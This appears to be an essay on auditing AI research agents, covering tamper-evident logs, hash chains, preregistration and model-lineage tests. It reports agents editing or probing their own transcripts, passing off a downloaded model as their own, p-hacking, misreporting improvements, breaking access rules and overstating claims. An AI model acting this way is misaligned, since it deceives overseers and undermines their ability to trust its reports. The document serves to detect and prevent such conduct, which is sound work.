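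*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes three kinds of link in a provenance graph. A link is instrumented if the software running the agent recorded it automatically, for example by logging that a job opened a file. It is inferred if a person or an AI model worked it out afterwards. It is declared if the agent reported it, and declared links are the weakest. "This run used dataset D" could be any of the three, so the graph should label each link with its origin.

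### Logs out of the agent's reach

HarnessAudit, a test of agent safety by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), keeps its own record of each run instead of relying on the agent's account. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and passes messages between agents. HarnessAudit records every message and every tool call, with the call's inputs and result, in a log to which it only adds lines. It also saves the state of the agents' environment before and after the run. The agents don't see the rules for judging them, and scoring starts only after they have finished.

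Liu and colleagues tested agents on 210 tasks, such as processing refunds and fixing software, and found that they often completed the task but broke rules while doing it. Claude Opus 4.6, running in an open-source harness called OpenClaw, scored 0.74 out of 1 for completing tasks but only 0.17 for keeping to the files and records it was allowed to use. The scoring is harsh, because even calling an unnecessary tool lowers the score and four serious violations reduce it to zero. Still, a reviewer who saw only the final answers would have missed these violations.

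The agents mostly chose reasonable tools but used them on the wrong things, such as another customer's record. A log entry that contains only "read file" would not show this mistake. The log of a machine learning run has to include which file the agent read, because reading the training data is routine but reading the test questions may not be.

HarnessAudit takes some of its evidence from the software under test. For Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, it reads the session files that each product writes and converts them to a common format. These files are much better evidence than a model's summary because the model does not write them as part of its answer. But an agent that can run any command might be able to edit them if they are stored on its machine under its user account. In one incident in 2026, agents looked into altering their own transcripts.

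*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which a separate machine decides whether each tool call may go ahead. The agent's machine holds neither the keys nor the rules. Every decision adds a row to a log on the separate machine, so the agent cannot use a protected tool without leaving an entry. But if the permitted action is "run `train.py`", the log gets only one row, whatever the script does.

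### Hash chains

Moving the log away from the agent leaves the people who run the platform. A company that wants a good result may have as much reason to tidy up the record as the agent does. A hash chain makes later changes detectable. Call the log's entries $e_1, e_2, e_3$ and so on, and let $H$ be a hash function such as SHA-256, for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. The hash stored with each entry is

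$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i),$$

where $\|$ means joining two pieces of text end to end. Each hash therefore depends on its own entry and, through the previous hash, on every entry before it. The chain begins from a fixed value $h_0$. In the program that Ojewale and colleagues published, this is the word "GENESIS".

Suppose the log in the invented case has five entries, and the third records that the training job opened the test questions. Someone later changes that entry so that it records the job opening the settings file instead. The hashes here are made up and shortened to four characters; real SHA-256 hashes have 64.

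| $i$ | Entry | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training starts from checkpoint B | 4f1a | 4f1a |
| 2 | Job opens dataset D | 90c7 | 90c7 |
| 3 | Job opens the test questions (changed to "the settings file") | b35e | 17d2 |
| 4 | Training ends after 9.6 GPU-hours | 2a88 | e604 |
| 5 | Evaluation gives 61.4% | d91b | 5c3f |

An auditor's program checks the log from the start. At the third entry it computes 17d2, finds b35e in the file, and reports a mismatch. If the forger also replaces b35e with 17d2, the third entry passes but the fourth fails, because its hash, 2a88, was computed from b35e. To remove the mismatch, the forger has to replace all three hashes from the third entry to the last.

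Anyone who can write to the whole log can change an entry and recompute the hashes in a fraction of a second, and the new chain will be consistent. As *aiAuthZ* acknowledges, only a copy of the last hash kept somewhere else can expose a complete rewrite. If the reviewer received the original last hash, d91b, by email on the night of the run, she will see that the log now ends in 5c3f. The log's keeper could also publish the hash or store it in a place that allows additions but no changes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) builds on a method that places a hash on a public blockchain at intervals. Entries added since the last copy are still unprotected, so hourly copies leave up to an hour of the log open to rewriting.

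An outside copy is also necessary to detect entries missing from the end of the log. If someone deletes the last of five entries, the first four still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has cut the log short, but this requires an outside copy to compare against.

Digital signatures add some protection. If each entry is signed with a key that a forger doesn't have, the forger can recompute the hashes but can't sign an altered entry. Neither the agent nor anyone with an interest in the result must have access to the key.

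### Proving one entry among a million

A hash chain has to be checked entry by entry. If someone has only the last hash of a million-entry log, the log's keeper would have to supply nearly all the entries after a particular early one to prove that the log contains it. This is slow, and most of those entries may be confidential.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, the program hashes each one to get $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. It then computes $H(a\,\|\,b)$ and $H(c\,\|\,d)$, and hashes these two together to get a single value called the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the keeper supplies the entry, $d$ and $H(a\,\|\,b)$. The reviewer hashes the entry to get $c$, computes $H(c\,\|\,d)$, hashes $H(a\,\|\,b)$ together with it, and checks that the result is the root.

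A proof for a log of four entries therefore needs two hashes. Each doubling of the log adds one hash, so a log of $n$ entries needs about $\log_2 n$. For a million entries, that is about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The proof does not disclose the text of any other entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* mentions a project, ProofTrail, that uses such proofs for receipts of agents' tool calls. As with a chain, the reviewer needs a copy of the root from a source she trusts.

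These methods are well understood, but agent software rarely uses them. Wang and colleagues found no established guarantee against tampering in the descriptions of the systems they reviewed. Those systems write ordinary logs that the agent's operator could edit. These logs are good enough for debugging, where the person reading the log is usually the person who made it.

### What if nobody logged the event?

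Hash chains and Merkle trees cannot reveal an event that was never logged. If the training job opened the test questions and no program recorded it, the log has four entries instead of five, and all four pass every check. An entry that was false when written also passes.

The best remedy is to compare the log with records that other systems keep for their own purposes. A scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, records when each job started and stopped. A storage system can record which account opened which file, and a cloud company's bill lists processor time and paid services. Suppose the run records in the invented case add up to 9.6 GPU-hours, but the bill shows 14. The reviewer can then ask what happened in the other 4.4 hours. If the storage log shows that the agent's account opened the test set at 2:10, but the only recorded evaluation began at 6:00, she can ask why the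 agent opened it before then.

The agent usually can't edit scheduler, billing and storage records, and the cloud company has its own reasons to count hours correctly. But these records lack detail. The agents in *PostTrainBench* each had one processor for ten hours, which a scheduler might list as a single job even if the agent trained twenty models. A storage log may show that the agent copied a whole folder, but not which files it later read. Comparisons with these records work best when the platform makes the agent submit every training run as a separate job.

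### Storage and privacy

Protecting the record against undetected changes takes little storage or time. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a measurement of about 512 bytes and 48 millionths of a second for each entry in a hash-chained log. At that size, a run with a thousand entries would need about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would need about half a terabyte of storage daily.

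These figures exclude the contents, which the log only points to. A model with 4 billion weights takes up about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so one saved checkpoint needs as much space as the log entries of about 16,000 runs. A laboratory can store a log of every event but may not have room for every checkpoint. If it deletes a checkpoint and keeps the hash, a reviewer can use the hash to identify another copy if one turns up, but she can't test the checkpoint without a copy.

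Privacy is a harder problem, because a full trace can contain passwords, personal data from a training set or a company's unpublished work. Deleting sensitive entries would break the chain, and a reviewer could not tell whether an entry was removed for privacy or missing for another reason. Yin and colleagues therefore want redaction to remove access to an entry's contents but keep the record that the event took place. *aiAuthZ* does this by storing the contents separately in encrypted form. Its chain covers the decisions and the hashes of the contents, so the operator can erase the contents after a set period and reviewers can still verify the chain.

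A plain hash can leak information. If the hidden text is a name from a list of a thousand patients, anyone with the list can hash every name and see which one matches. Adding a long secret random number to the text before hashing prevents this.

Redaction also hides evidence from the reviewer. If the agent made a training file that contains test questions, she can't tell from the file's hash. The contents of training files should therefore stay available at least until someone has compared them with the test, even if only a few trusted people may see them.

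### Is an agent's written reasoning good evidence?

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a trace usually includes it. Wang and colleagues warn against reading this as an explanation of what the agent did, because the reasoning is text that the model produced, not a measurement of the computation behind its choice. A model can cite a document that had no effect on its answer, or act on something in its memory that it never mentions. A tamper-proof log can prove that the agent wrote a reason but not that the agent acted on it, so in their terms the reason is still a declared link.

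Human explanations are also unreliable, as Mo concedes, but scientists have ways to catch and deter false ones. Colleagues can question a researcher, and she may lose her reputation or job if her account proves false. An agent has no career to lose, and its answers to questions may be no more accurate than its first explanation.

A reviewer can test a stated reason by experiment. Suppose the agent wrote that it chose a small batch size because memory was short. She can restore the session to the moment before the choice, change the reported available memory to a higher figure, and let the agent choose again. The agent's choices can vary between attempts, so she has to repeat this several times with and without the change. If the agent picks the small batch equally often either way, the shortage of memory probably wasn't the reason. The test requires a full copy of what the model received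 at that moment, and is too much work to run on more than a few important decisions.

Written reasoning can still be useful without such a test. MiniMax M2.5's comment about overfitting and GPT-5.1 Codex Max's early note about the API rule are good evidence of what the agents had noticed, because an agent with an innocent purpose would be unlikely to write them.

Innocent explanations are weaker evidence. Suppose 60% of honest agents and 60% of agents that are deliberately holding back would explain a poor learning rate as a safe choice. This explanation should not change the reviewer's mind at all, because it is equally likely in both cases. For the same reason, she learns little from an absence of suspicious reasoning unless she knows how often agents that break the rules write about doing so.

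A reviewer can answer many questions without knowing the agent's reasons. Mo draws on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how a scientist arrives at an idea and how she justifies it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the structure of benzene came to him in a dream, but chemists accepted it because of the evidence.

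## How can a reviewer find out about the runs that were not reported?

The number of attempts behind a score is an exception to Reichenbach's distinction because it is part of how a researcher arrived at a result and also affects how strong the evidence is. In the invented case, the score of 61.4% is fair evidence for the method if the agent trained only one model. If it trained 20 and reported the best, part of the score is luck, though the report could read the same.

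In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) counted 6,115 experiments in the logs of 91 agent sessions from *PostTrainBench*, about 67 for each final score. In three cases, a GPT model reran one recipe with different seeds and kept the best result. Ding and colleagues call this p-hacking (trying many analyses until one works) and add that a typical agent pipeline has no record of the discarded comparisons.

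### The best of 20 runs

Suppose the agent fine-tuned B 20 times, changing only the random seed, and reported the highest test score. The 20 models are equally good, and their scores vary around the average with a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of 0.8 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of $n$ runs will on average beat the mean by $c_n\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and

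$$c_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\; n\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx.$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $x$, and $\Phi(x)^{n-1}$ is the chance that the other $n-1$ runs all fall below $x$. For 20 runs, $c_n$ is 1.87, so the best run scores about 1.87 × 0.8 = 1.5 points above the average. An average run would have scored 59.9%, which is 1.9 points above the 58.0% baseline instead of 3.4.

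| Runs | $c_n$ | Points due to luck | What remains of the 3.4 points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.1 | 0.3 |

Luck raises the best score by 1.5 points when the agent makes 20 runs instead of one, but by only another 1.1 points when it makes 1,000. A reviewer can therefore manage with a rough count of the runs, as long as she knows whether the agent made one or many. She also needs the scores of the other runs, because she can't estimate the standard deviation from the best score alone.

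### Choosing by the test score

The luck inflates the reported score only if the agent chose the winner by its test score. If it had chosen by validation score and then tested the winner once, the luck would have inflated the validation score, and the test score of these equally good models would average 59.9%. *When to Call an LLM* (2026) gives a real example from emotion recognition. A search with 20 trials found settings that seemed to raise the score on one dataset from 59.5 to 62.9, but the tuned model scored 59.8 on the test set. Some of the difference may come from an easier validation set, but the gains on the other datasets shrank similarly.

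Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the effect of choosing models by test score in Orcetra, their own program that searches automatically for a good model. Orcetra had scored dozens of candidates on the test set and reported the best, while its two competitors used the test set once. Choosing by test score inflated accuracy by an average of 0.27 points compared with choosing by validation score. It made no difference on two thirds of the datasets and added 3.25 points on the most affected one.

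A common rule of thumb, $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$, had put the inflation at up to 1.30 points. This was too high mainly because Zhang and Zhao took $\sigma$ from the textbook error of a single score. All the candidates answered the same questions, so an easy set raised every score without giving any candidate an advantage. The textbook error is also too large in the invented case. For 1,000 questions and a score near 60%, it is 1.55 points, almost twice the 0.8-point spread of the 20 scores.

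Real runs also differ in quality, so a longer search can find a better model. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) points out that this makes the best score unsuitable for comparing methods, because it rises with the number of models trained. *Show Your Work* (2019) recommends reporting the expected best validation score for each number of settings tried, so that a reader can compare two methods at 5 tries each, or at 20. This works only if the researcher has kept the results of all the tries.

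### An entry before the launch

An experiment registry is a list in which every run gets an entry before it starts. For the fine-tuning of B, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Fine-tuning B on D improves its chemistry answers |
| Primary metric | Share of the 1,000 test questions answered correctly, using the approved scoring script |
| Planned comparisons | Average of five fine-tuned models against B, with the same settings for both |
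| Budget | Five runs, 2.5 GPU-hours |
| Stopping rule | Stop after five seeds; restart a job only if it crashes, with the same seed |
| Outcome | Blank until the runs end, then the result or the reason for abandoning them |

Fixing the primary metric in advance prevents the agent from switching to another measure on which the model happened to do well. The stopping rule is needed because an agent that keeps trying seeds until it gets a good score will eventually get one. If the average run scores 59.9% and the standard deviation is 0.8, an agent that stops only when it reaches 61% will need about 12 runs on average.

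An experiment tracker has no entry for a run whose script never calls it. A registry can close this loophole if the platform issues a number for each entry and the scheduler refuses any job without one. An agent can still abandon a run, but the open entry will show that it did. Ordinary logs can also omit evidence. When Shi and colleagues checked *PostTrainBench* sessions for cheating, they missed one of the 11 sessions in which the benchmark's auditors had found it, because the logs did not include the script that prepared the training data.

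Entries also need to be permanent. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. The site let selected companies test many versions privately and withhold the scores they didn't want. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private models there in the month before it released Llama 4. They recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but this does not weaken the argument for publishing every score.

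### Comparing the registry with the GPU-hours

A comparison with the scheduler's records, which can reveal gaps in a log, also puts an upper limit on the number of unregistered runs. If $G_{\text{used}}$ is the number of GPU-hours the agent used, $G_{\text{reg}}$ the number that its registered runs account for, and $g$ the cost of the cheapest useful run, then

$$n_{\text{hidden}}\le\frac{G_{\text{used}}-G_{\text{reg}}}{g}.$$

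Suppose one fine-tuning run takes 0.45 GPU-hours. The registry lists one run, but the scheduler shows 9.0 GPU-hours for the agent's account. The other 8.55 hours are enough for 19 more runs, so the reported run could be the best of 20. The agent stayed within its limit of 10 GPU-hours, so a reviewer who checked only the budget would find nothing wrong.

Crashed jobs or a processor that sat idle while the agent wrote code may explain the missing time, so the reviewer should ask for the job list before assuming there were hidden runs. The bound also depends on $g$, because an agent that stops weak runs early can fit many more runs into the same time.

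A reviewer can't reliably tell from computing time how often the agent used the test set, because one training run can save 20 checkpoints and scoring them all may take only minutes. To count these attempts, the platform can keep the test questions on a separate server that does the scoring and logs every request. Zhang and Zhao suggest that in any search program, code that makes decisions should read a test result only once.

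Their audit also shows why a report should include the time actually used. Orcetra had a limit of 60 seconds per dataset but used a median of 120, because it checked the clock only between candidates. This overrun was visible in the logs but not in the results table. Zhang and Zhao then reran 143 datasets with an enforced limit, equal computing power for each program and no selection on the test set. Orcetra's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. They attribute only 4.8 points of the drop to selection on the test set and most of the rest to unequal computing time.

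### Did registration change what researchers report?

Preregistration, or registering a study in advance, comes from clinical trials. ClinicalTrials.gov, a US registry that opened in 2000, asks researchers to state their primary outcome beforehand. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none were registered in advance and 17 reported a significant benefit on their primary outcome. All 25 later trials were registered, and only two reported a benefit.

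Twelve of those 25 trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to pick their primary outcome afterwards, about half of the trials could have reported success. This is the best evidence that registration made the difference, but it isn't conclusive, because other things also changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found little support for two rival explanations, tougher comparison treatments and industry funding, but a shortage of effective new drugs is harder to rule out.

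Many researchers registered a clinical trial and never posted its results. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* reports that the share of completed trials with results in the registry rose from between 8.7% and 24.5% in earlier years to 36% for 2007, when the registry opened a results database. Some of the missing results may have appeared in journals. A stricter registry for AI agents could refuse new entries from an agent until it has closed its old ones.

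Psychologists adopted preregistration after many of their findings failed to hold up. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites a project that repeated published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had significant results, compared with only 36% of the repeats. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Careful researchers may be more likely to preregister, so preregistration itself may not account for all of this difference.

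In machine learning, preregistration has mostly remained a proposal. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) wrote questions for NLP researchers to answer in advance and argued for registered reports, which reviewers assess before the experiments begin. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) mentions several workshops that accepted only preregistered work. It suggests that researchers who can't name the final settings in advance could register the procedure for choosing them. This would suit AI agents, because their work is largely making such choices.

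Vaccaro's own proposal concerns experiments that treat language models as subjects, as psychologists do with people. She tested models for anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull later estimates towards it, in 2,430 versions of one experiment. The versions differed in details such as the model, the wording and the handling of outliers. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse. A researcher could have reported any one of these results, and publishing the code for that version would not have revealed the others.

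### Agents that commit to a plan

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) applies these ideas to research agents. An agent chooses its own question, analyses public data on a laptop and writes a paper. The agent must commit each plan to the version history before it runs the experiments that use the plan. It also keeps a list of its claims, with the evidence for each and a label showing whether it is exploratory. A second AI model then reruns the study and checks that the plans came before the results.

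Fujimura reports five complete studies, on subjects such as tree cover and wetlands. The final papers contain 83 claims, 54 of which the agents labelled exploratory. A reader can therefore give more weight to the other 29, which a conventional paper might not have separated from the exploratory ones.

The plans also exposed omissions, because they gave the AI reviewer something to compare the drafts with. One study tested whether satellite data help to match wetlands with similar water levels through the year. The agent had planned a control in which it shuffled the satellite data so that they no longer matched their locations. The shuffled data changed the result as much as the real data did. Before seeing any results, the agent had written a rule for qualifying its claim in such a case, but it ignored the rule in its draft and presented the gain in the abstract. The reviewer noticed, and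 the agent rewrote the paper to say that it had not established a benefit from the satellite data. In another draft, the abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results.

The system is weaker as a registry because the agent keeps these records in its own directory. In three studies, the agent mistook an old message for a new one after the software compressed its session, and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. Fujimura used separate records for all the timings. The commitments also cover plans rather than individual jobs, so a reviewer counting the attempts under each plan would have to rely largely on the agent's own timeline.

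Fujimura also departed from a plan, which called for an evaluation of five new studies that excluded a pilot. After seeing three results, Fujimura counted the pilot as the first of the five and never ran the last one. The paper reports this as a deviation, and readers can judge the change because the original plan exists.

### Can exploration be registered?

The usual objection to pre-registration is that exploratory research has no hypothesis to register. An agent improving a training recipe may not know what it will try in an hour, and holding it to its first idea would keep it from exploring. Some critics go further and object to the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) cites one paper whose title calls that distinction misguided.

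Vaccaro replies that researchers can explore as much as they like if they label the work as exploration. An agent's entry might read "exploratory: vary the learning rate and the data mix, up to 40 runs, validation set only". The agent isn't committed to any one idea, but a reviewer can see how many attempts it took to produce a finding. If a recipe looks promising, the agent opens a second entry for a confirmatory test with new seeds and unused questions. It can also register decisions in stages. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the researcher commits in advance to giving the model a longer context if pilot accuracy falls below 20%.

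This reply is convincing, and writing entries is less of a burden for agents than for people, because an agent can fill in a form in seconds. A count of runs is also more useful when experiments are cheap, because a researcher can more easily repeat them until one succeeds. The economist John Horton and colleagues have argued, by contrast, that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds.

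It is harder to stop a researcher from running the experiment first and registering it afterwards. Vaccaro's form includes a question about the history of pilot tests, but it relies on the researcher to answer honestly. A platform that runs an agent's jobs can check the answer against the scheduler's record of when each earlier job started. Entries can also be too vague. Almost any result would fit a hypothesis such as "improve performance". A program can reject an entry that lacks a metric or a limit, but a person may have to judge whether the hypothesis is specific enough for a result to contradict it.

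### When there are thousands of runs

No reviewer will read 5,000 registry entries, so the agent can register a large search as one entry that gives the range of settings, the maximum number of runs and the rule for choosing a winner. The platform logs each run automatically, and the reviewer reads one plan and looks at the number of runs and the spread of scores. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) uses a similar design to compare training methods. Each method gets 20 trials, the validation set determines the winning trial, and the test set determines its score. The benchmark repeats this five times and uses the median, so nobody gains by running a longer search.

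The best-of-$n$ calculation assumes that the runs are independent. But an agent uses each result to decide what to try next, so the test examples it reuses become a less reliable measure of improvement. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this over 200 rounds in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*. In each round, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest cover, and the experiment used the same 2,000 examples to decide whether to keep one. They then checked every accepted change on 50,000 examples not used in the search. Under the simplest rule, which keeps the candidate with the largest gain, 75 of about 390 accepted changes had not helped.

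Their remedy has two parts. The model learns only whether a change was accepted, not its score, and the evidence required rises as the search goes on. In round $t$, after $p$ accepted changes and with $K$ candidates per round, the permitted chance of error for one comparison is

$$\delta=\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of even one false acceptance in the whole search. The term $\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p}$ counts the different histories of acceptances that the model could have seen, and the extra factor of $K$ covers the candidates in the current round. With $\alpha$ at 5% and eight candidates, $\delta$ is 1 in 640 in the first round. By round 100, after three acceptances, it is about 4 in $10^{16}$. With this rule the search accepted about three changes instead of 13, none of them false, and the final program improved by 7.02 points,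 compared with 7.04 under the simplest rule. The guarantee fails if the agent tries candidates that nobody counts, so it depends on a complete registry.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) found much less to worry about in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. Their agents worked on eight machine learning tasks for up to several hundred rounds each, and the validation scores stayed close to the scores on hidden data throughout. The gap widened when the researchers let agents see the individual validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. Validation scores then reached a new high at 102 points, and at 38 of these the validation score was more than 10% better than the hidden score.

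The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, reusing examples inflated the final improvement by only 0.43 points under the simplest rule, even though a fifth of the steps were worthless. Most of those steps had shown only small gains, and the large gains were real. Bertran and colleagues also used validation sets of at least 5,000 examples, where luck has less effect than in a test of 1,000 questions.

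A reviewer can therefore put more trust in a large overall gain from a long search than in the agent's account of which changes produced it. Shi and colleagues checked such accounts against logged results in two other benchmarks, one on training a small language model faster and one on chip design. Of the experiments that agents called improvements, only 16% in the training benchmark and 29% in the chip design benchmark had beaten the best result so far. In the training benchmark, 60% of the follow-up experiments built on a gain that wasn't real.

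## How can a reviewer tell where a model came from and whether its training was approved?

When an agent builds on an earlier result, it often starts the next run from a checkpoint that the earlier run saved. Any fault in that checkpoint, such as test questions in its training data, can carry over to every model trained from it. To find out what a model may have inherited, a reviewer needs the model's lineage, meaning the chain of parent checkpoints, data and training steps behind it.

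### Lineage as a graph

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) describes a family of models as a directed graph, in which each point is a model and arrows run from each parent to every model fine-tuned from it. Each fine-tuned model has only one parent, so the graph is a tree with the base model at its root. Descendants of a different base model form a separate tree.

An audit needs a more detailed graph. Its points should be checkpoints, including those saved partway through a run, and each arrow should be labeled with the number of the run that led from one checkpoint to the next. Some models have two parents because researchers merged two models by averaging their weights.

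Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, is harder to classify. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) don't count the new model as a descendant if it started from fresh weights, because it inherited no weights from the other model. But someone who forbids an agent to use a certain model probably means to forbid using its answers too, so the record should list the model that supplied the answers as a data source.

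If test questions turn up in one checkpoint's training data, a reviewer can also follow the graph's arrows forward to find every later model whose scores are in doubt.

### A hash for the weights and a hash for the recipe

A weights hash, computed from the model file, identifies the model. If the file that scored 61.4% in the invented case has the same hash as the file the agent hands in, they are the same model. A recipe hash identifies how someone supposedly made the model. It combines the hash of the parent's weights with hashes of the code, data, settings and seed:

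$$w=H(\text{weights}),\qquad r=H(w_{\text{parent}}\,\|\,h_{\text{code}}\,\|\,h_{\text{data}}\,\|\,h_{\text{settings}}\,\|\,h_{\text{seed}}).$$

If the agent adds a single example to dataset D, $r$ changes. The reviewer can also use the parent's weights hash to find the parent's entry, which has its own recipe, and repeat this step back to the base model.

A reviewer cannot tell from the weights hash how a model was made, and anyone can compute a recipe hash without training anything. In *PostTrainBench*, Kimi K2.5 downloaded an official model and submitted it as its own. It could have included the recipe hash of an approved run with those weights, and both hashes would have been correct even though that recipe had not produced the model.

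A reviewer needs evidence that the recorded recipe produced the weights. The simplest way to provide it is for the training platform, not the agent, to hash both the recipe and the weights and record the two hashes in one entry when the job ends. Someone can also test the link by rerunning the recipe. If the weights come out different, the recipe may be incomplete or the record may be false. If two different recipes are recorded with the same weights hash, either the difference between them had no effect, as with a setting that the code never reads, or one of the records is false.

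Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested this kind of link for quantisation, a much simpler process than training. Quantisation shrinks a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, and many people run the quantised file instead of the original. Liu and Tsai checked 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantised models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, to see whether an outsider could recreate a file exactly from what its publisher had recorded. The source material was available for 148 of the collections, but none of the 198 recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used to make the files, so none met that standard.

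The problem was mostly missing information. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate the files in four collections that did disclose their inputs. Using only the published details, they could not reproduce any of the files in a common 4-bit format. After they supplied one compiler setting and, for some models, the exact number format of each group of weights, seven of eight quantised files came out identical to the last bit on one type of processor, and five of eight on another. A recipe hash should therefore cover the software environment and hardware as well as the five items in the formula. Training involves many more calculations than quantisation, so small differences have more chances to build up.

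### Does this checkpoint descend from B?

Suppose the agent submits a checkpoint, F, and reports that it fine-tuned B on D for 9.6 GPU-hours. According to the settings, the run took 6,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 500 steps.

The reviewer first compares the hash of the approved parent model, B, with the hash the platform computed when the job loaded its starting weights. If they differ, the agent may have used another model or saved the same weights in a different file format, so the reviewer should compare the weights themselves before objecting. If the only hash of the starting weights comes from the agent's own report, a match is weak evidence that the job started from B.

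Next she looks at the intermediate checkpoints, which should move gradually away from B. Adam, the most common training method for language models, usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step. If the learning rate is 0.00001, few weights should change by more than about 0.005 in 500 steps. A much larger jump suggests that the job loaded something else partway through. An agent could invent intermediate checkpoints by averaging B and F in different proportions, but these would lie on a straight line between the two models, which real training rarely follows. Repeating the training between two checkpoints is a stronger test but takes more computing time.

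The third check compares the training time with both the budget and the amount of work. A common estimate is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, a token being a word or piece of a word. If B has 4 billion weights and the run processed 288 million tokens, that makes

$$6\times(4\times10^{9})\times(2.88\times10^{8})\approx 6.9\times10^{18}$$

operations. A processor that manages 200 trillion a second would need 9.6 hours, which agrees with the report and is within the limit of 10. If the scheduler shows that the job ran for only 20 minutes, F can't have come from this recipe, even though the agent stayed well within its budget.

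Finally, the reviewer compares F's weights with those of B and public models. Finding that F is related to B doesn't show that the agent started from B, because it could have started from a public instruction-tuned version of B, called P here. To check for this, the reviewer can subtract B's weights from F's to see what training changed, and do the same for P. If the agent started from P and trained it a little more, F's changes will include nearly all of P's. The cosine between $F-B$ and $P-B$, which measures how far two sets of changes point the same way, will then be close to 1. If the agent started from B, the cosine should be much lower. How much lower depends on how similar F's training was to P's, so the reviewer needs a few other models fine-tuned from B for comparison.

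| Check | F comes from B | F is P with a little more training |
|---|---|---|
| Parent hash in the agent's report | Matches B | May match B, because the agent wrote it |
| Parent hash from the platform | Matches B | Matches P |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Move gradually away from B | Missing, or far from B at the start |
| Training time | About 9.6 GPU-hours | Possibly minutes |
| Relation to B | Related | Related |
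| Overlap with P's changes | Low | Close to complete |

### Testing for shared ancestry

When the records are missing or suspect, a reviewer can test the models' weights. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) calculate how unlikely the similarity between two models would be if the models had started training from separate random weights.

The method depends on the order of a neural network's hidden units. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of these units, which are small calculations whose results later layers combine. Their order is arbitrary, because if someone shuffles them and rearranges the connecting weights to match, the model gives the same answers as before. The random weights at the start of training fix the order, and training doesn't shuffle it, so unit 5 of a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 5 of the model it was fine-tuned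 from. If two models started from separate random weights, unit 5 of one is no more like unit 5 of the other than like the other's unit 900.

The main test compares two models by matching each unit in one with the most similar unit in the other, then measuring how well the matching preserves the units' original order. It gives a p-value, the chance that two independently trained models would agree at least this well. A simpler version measures the distance between the two models' weights, then repeats the measurement with 99 randomly shuffled copies of one model. If the unshuffled model is closer than all 99 copies, the p-value is 1 in 100.

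Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 public models with the same architecture, or internal layout, as Meta's Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 shared an ancestor, and the tests found all of them. The main test gave p-values below $10^{-307}$. It even linked Llama 2 to Llemma, a mathematics model built from it with another 750 billion tokens of training, more than a third as many as Llama 2's own training used. The 69 pairs overlap because they come from only 21 models, so they are weaker evidence than 69 separate successes would be.

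The false alarm rate is easier to establish, because the method fixes it in advance. If a reviewer calls two models related whenever the p-value is below 0.01, she will wrongly match about one unrelated pair in a hundred. Comparing F with 1,000 unrelated public models would then produce about ten false matches, so she should use a much stricter threshold. That threshold would still detect relatives with p-values as small as those for the Llama family. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the problem of testing many candidates. Its method tests for significantly similar candidates, removes them, and repeats until none are left. It aims to find all the true relatives at a confidence level chosen in advance.

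Zhu and colleagues tested whether similar training alone could make two models look related. They trained two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The tests gave p-values between 0.03 and 0.93, which is little evidence of a relationship. Comparing models' answers is a less reliable way to tell whether they are related. CodeLlama, Meta's programming model, descends from Llama 2, but its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than did those of Amber, an independently trained model.

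### How could an agent defeat these tests?

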